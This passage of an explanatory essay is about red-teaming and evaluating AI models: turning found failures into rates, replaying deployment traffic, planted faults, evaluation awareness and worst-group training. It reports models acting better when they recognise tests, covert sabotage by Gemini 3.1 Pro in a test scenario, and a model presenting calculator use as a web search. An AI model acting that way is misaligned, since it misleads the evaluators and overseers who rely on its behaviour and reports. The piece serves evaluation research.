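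The judge needs as much attention as the search, because a search that rewards high scores will turn up the judge's mistakes more often than a random sample would. An early version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated searches often exploit such errors.

### From a found failure to a rate

A search keeps inputs because they fail, so the failure rate among them doesn't estimate the rate users will experience. It can also mislead about whether a new model will misbehave more or less often than the last. One of OpenAI's standard tests uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examines 13 cases in which some misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model's release.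 This test had correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as well as tossing a coin.

An input found by searching may also be one that nobody would ever write. One remedy is to search only among natural inputs, as Uesato and colleagues did by drawing every starting position from the ordinary distribution. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, apply the same idea to text by searching for kinds of query, such as "in Chinese, about family roles", instead of single prompts. A program trained on public conversations writes many realistic queries of each kind, and the search scores the kind by how badly the model answers them on average. A filter marks down queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

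Across seven models and 12 rules of conduct, searching for the worst case found worse kinds of query than random sampling did with the same number of tests. The failures were often caused by a combination of features. For example, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity if they were in Chinese and also asked for a sequential list.

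Failures found by searching also need to be retested, because some happen by chance. If 1,000 prompts to System A produce ten failures, running those ten prompts another 20 times each will produce about two failures in 200 tries. System B's ten failing prompts would fail in all 200 tries. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts and sampled many new replies to estimate a failure rate for each pattern. The rates ranged from 1% of replies to nearly all of them. Rewording a prompt shows whether the failure depends on its exact phrasing. Most of Murray and colleagues' reworded prompts still produced failures.

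Even when a failure survives rewording, nobody knows how common it is in use until somebody counts how often people send that kind of query. If a kind of query makes up one message in 5,000 and fails 30% of the time, it causes 60 failures per million messages. Searching for kinds of query makes this count possible because a classifier can look for queries that fit the same description in real traffic. If the kind is rare, though, the classifier's false alarms will distort the count.

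A developer can also use recent traffic to estimate how a new model will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent conversations and having the new model write a replacement. This method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases above. Its forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for how often the model used the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the live system. Across all 20 behaviours they tracked, the forecasts were no better than assuming no change, because many of the rates hardly changed.

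Replaying conversations can't replace a search for rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### When a search finds nothing

Random tests without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate. A search that finds nothing supports no such limit, because its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden fault. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 9% if the search would catch the fault 90% of the time, but only to 41% if it would catch the fault 30% of the time.

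Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting faults. Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed ten Claude models to behave oddly, each in a different way, and Bloom clearly separated nine of them from the ordinary versions. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the ordinary model did so just as much. This is a good result, but the researchers had specified which behaviour Bloom should look for, so it is weak evidence about faults that nobody has thought of.

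The catch rate also depends on which model does the searching. One planted instruction made the model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The instructed model scored about six points higher than the ordinary model on Bloom's ten-point scale when other models did the searching, but about one point higher when GPT-5 did.

A search that retests known failures can miss others once the known ones are fixed. Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler search that reran the starting positions from which the humanoid had fallen during training. It found no failures for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others. A company that retests a new model on last year's worst prompts could miss failures for the same reason.

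### Models that recognise a test

Many recent models can distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better when they detect a test. If a model detected 95% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, a true misbehaviour rate of 10% would appear as 0.5%. If it detected every test, searching would not find the misbehaviour, however long it went on.

Counting how often models mention being tested can badly understate how often they recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, while Opus 4.5 did so in 11.0%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier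 could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. This doesn't show that the difference in activity affects the models' behavior, and the classifier may partly be detecting differences in the prompts' style.

Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they might be in a test. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

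Making tests more realistic can keep models from recognising them as tests, but it can also make the results harder to interpret. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter for implausible moves by the auditing model. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they recognised the test. But the more realistic scenarios hid the opportunities to misbehave among routine material, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a realistic test can therefore mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

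Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the tool's results don't depend on an AI company. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and software a model has in actual use. Replayed conversations are harder still to tell from real use. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, against 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional evaluations. But replay can't cover situations that have never arisen in use, such as an agent's first chance to sabotage an experiment.

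### Training for the worst group

Once a developer knows which group a system serves worst, it can train the system to do better there. Group distributionally robust optimisation does this by choosing the model settings θ that minimise the largest group's loss instead of the average:

minimise over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_G(θ)

L_g is the average loss on group g, and "largest" refers to this loss, not to the size of the group. During training, the groups with the highest losses get more weight. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that this weighting did little by itself for large neural networks, which already fitted every group in the training data and failed only on new examples. Combined with stronger measures against overfitting, the weighting raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

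The usual objection to worst-group training is that it can raise the average error rate. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on 99% of traffic and 30% of the time on the other 1%, while a second model fails 4% of the time on everything. Worst-group training would select the second, which causes about 400 failures in 10,000 uses instead of 129. Whether the extra failures are acceptable depends on how bad they are and on what the small group is owed. A group full of mislabelled examples can also dominate the training, because no model can reduce its loss.

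Later work found a smaller conflict between average and worst-group accuracy, as well as methods that need less computation. In 2022, Idrissi and colleagues showed that simply balancing the groups in the training data often did about as well as worst-group training. In 2023, Xie and colleagues applied worst-group training to a small language model to decide how much of each kind of text to use in training a larger one. The larger model's average accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points.
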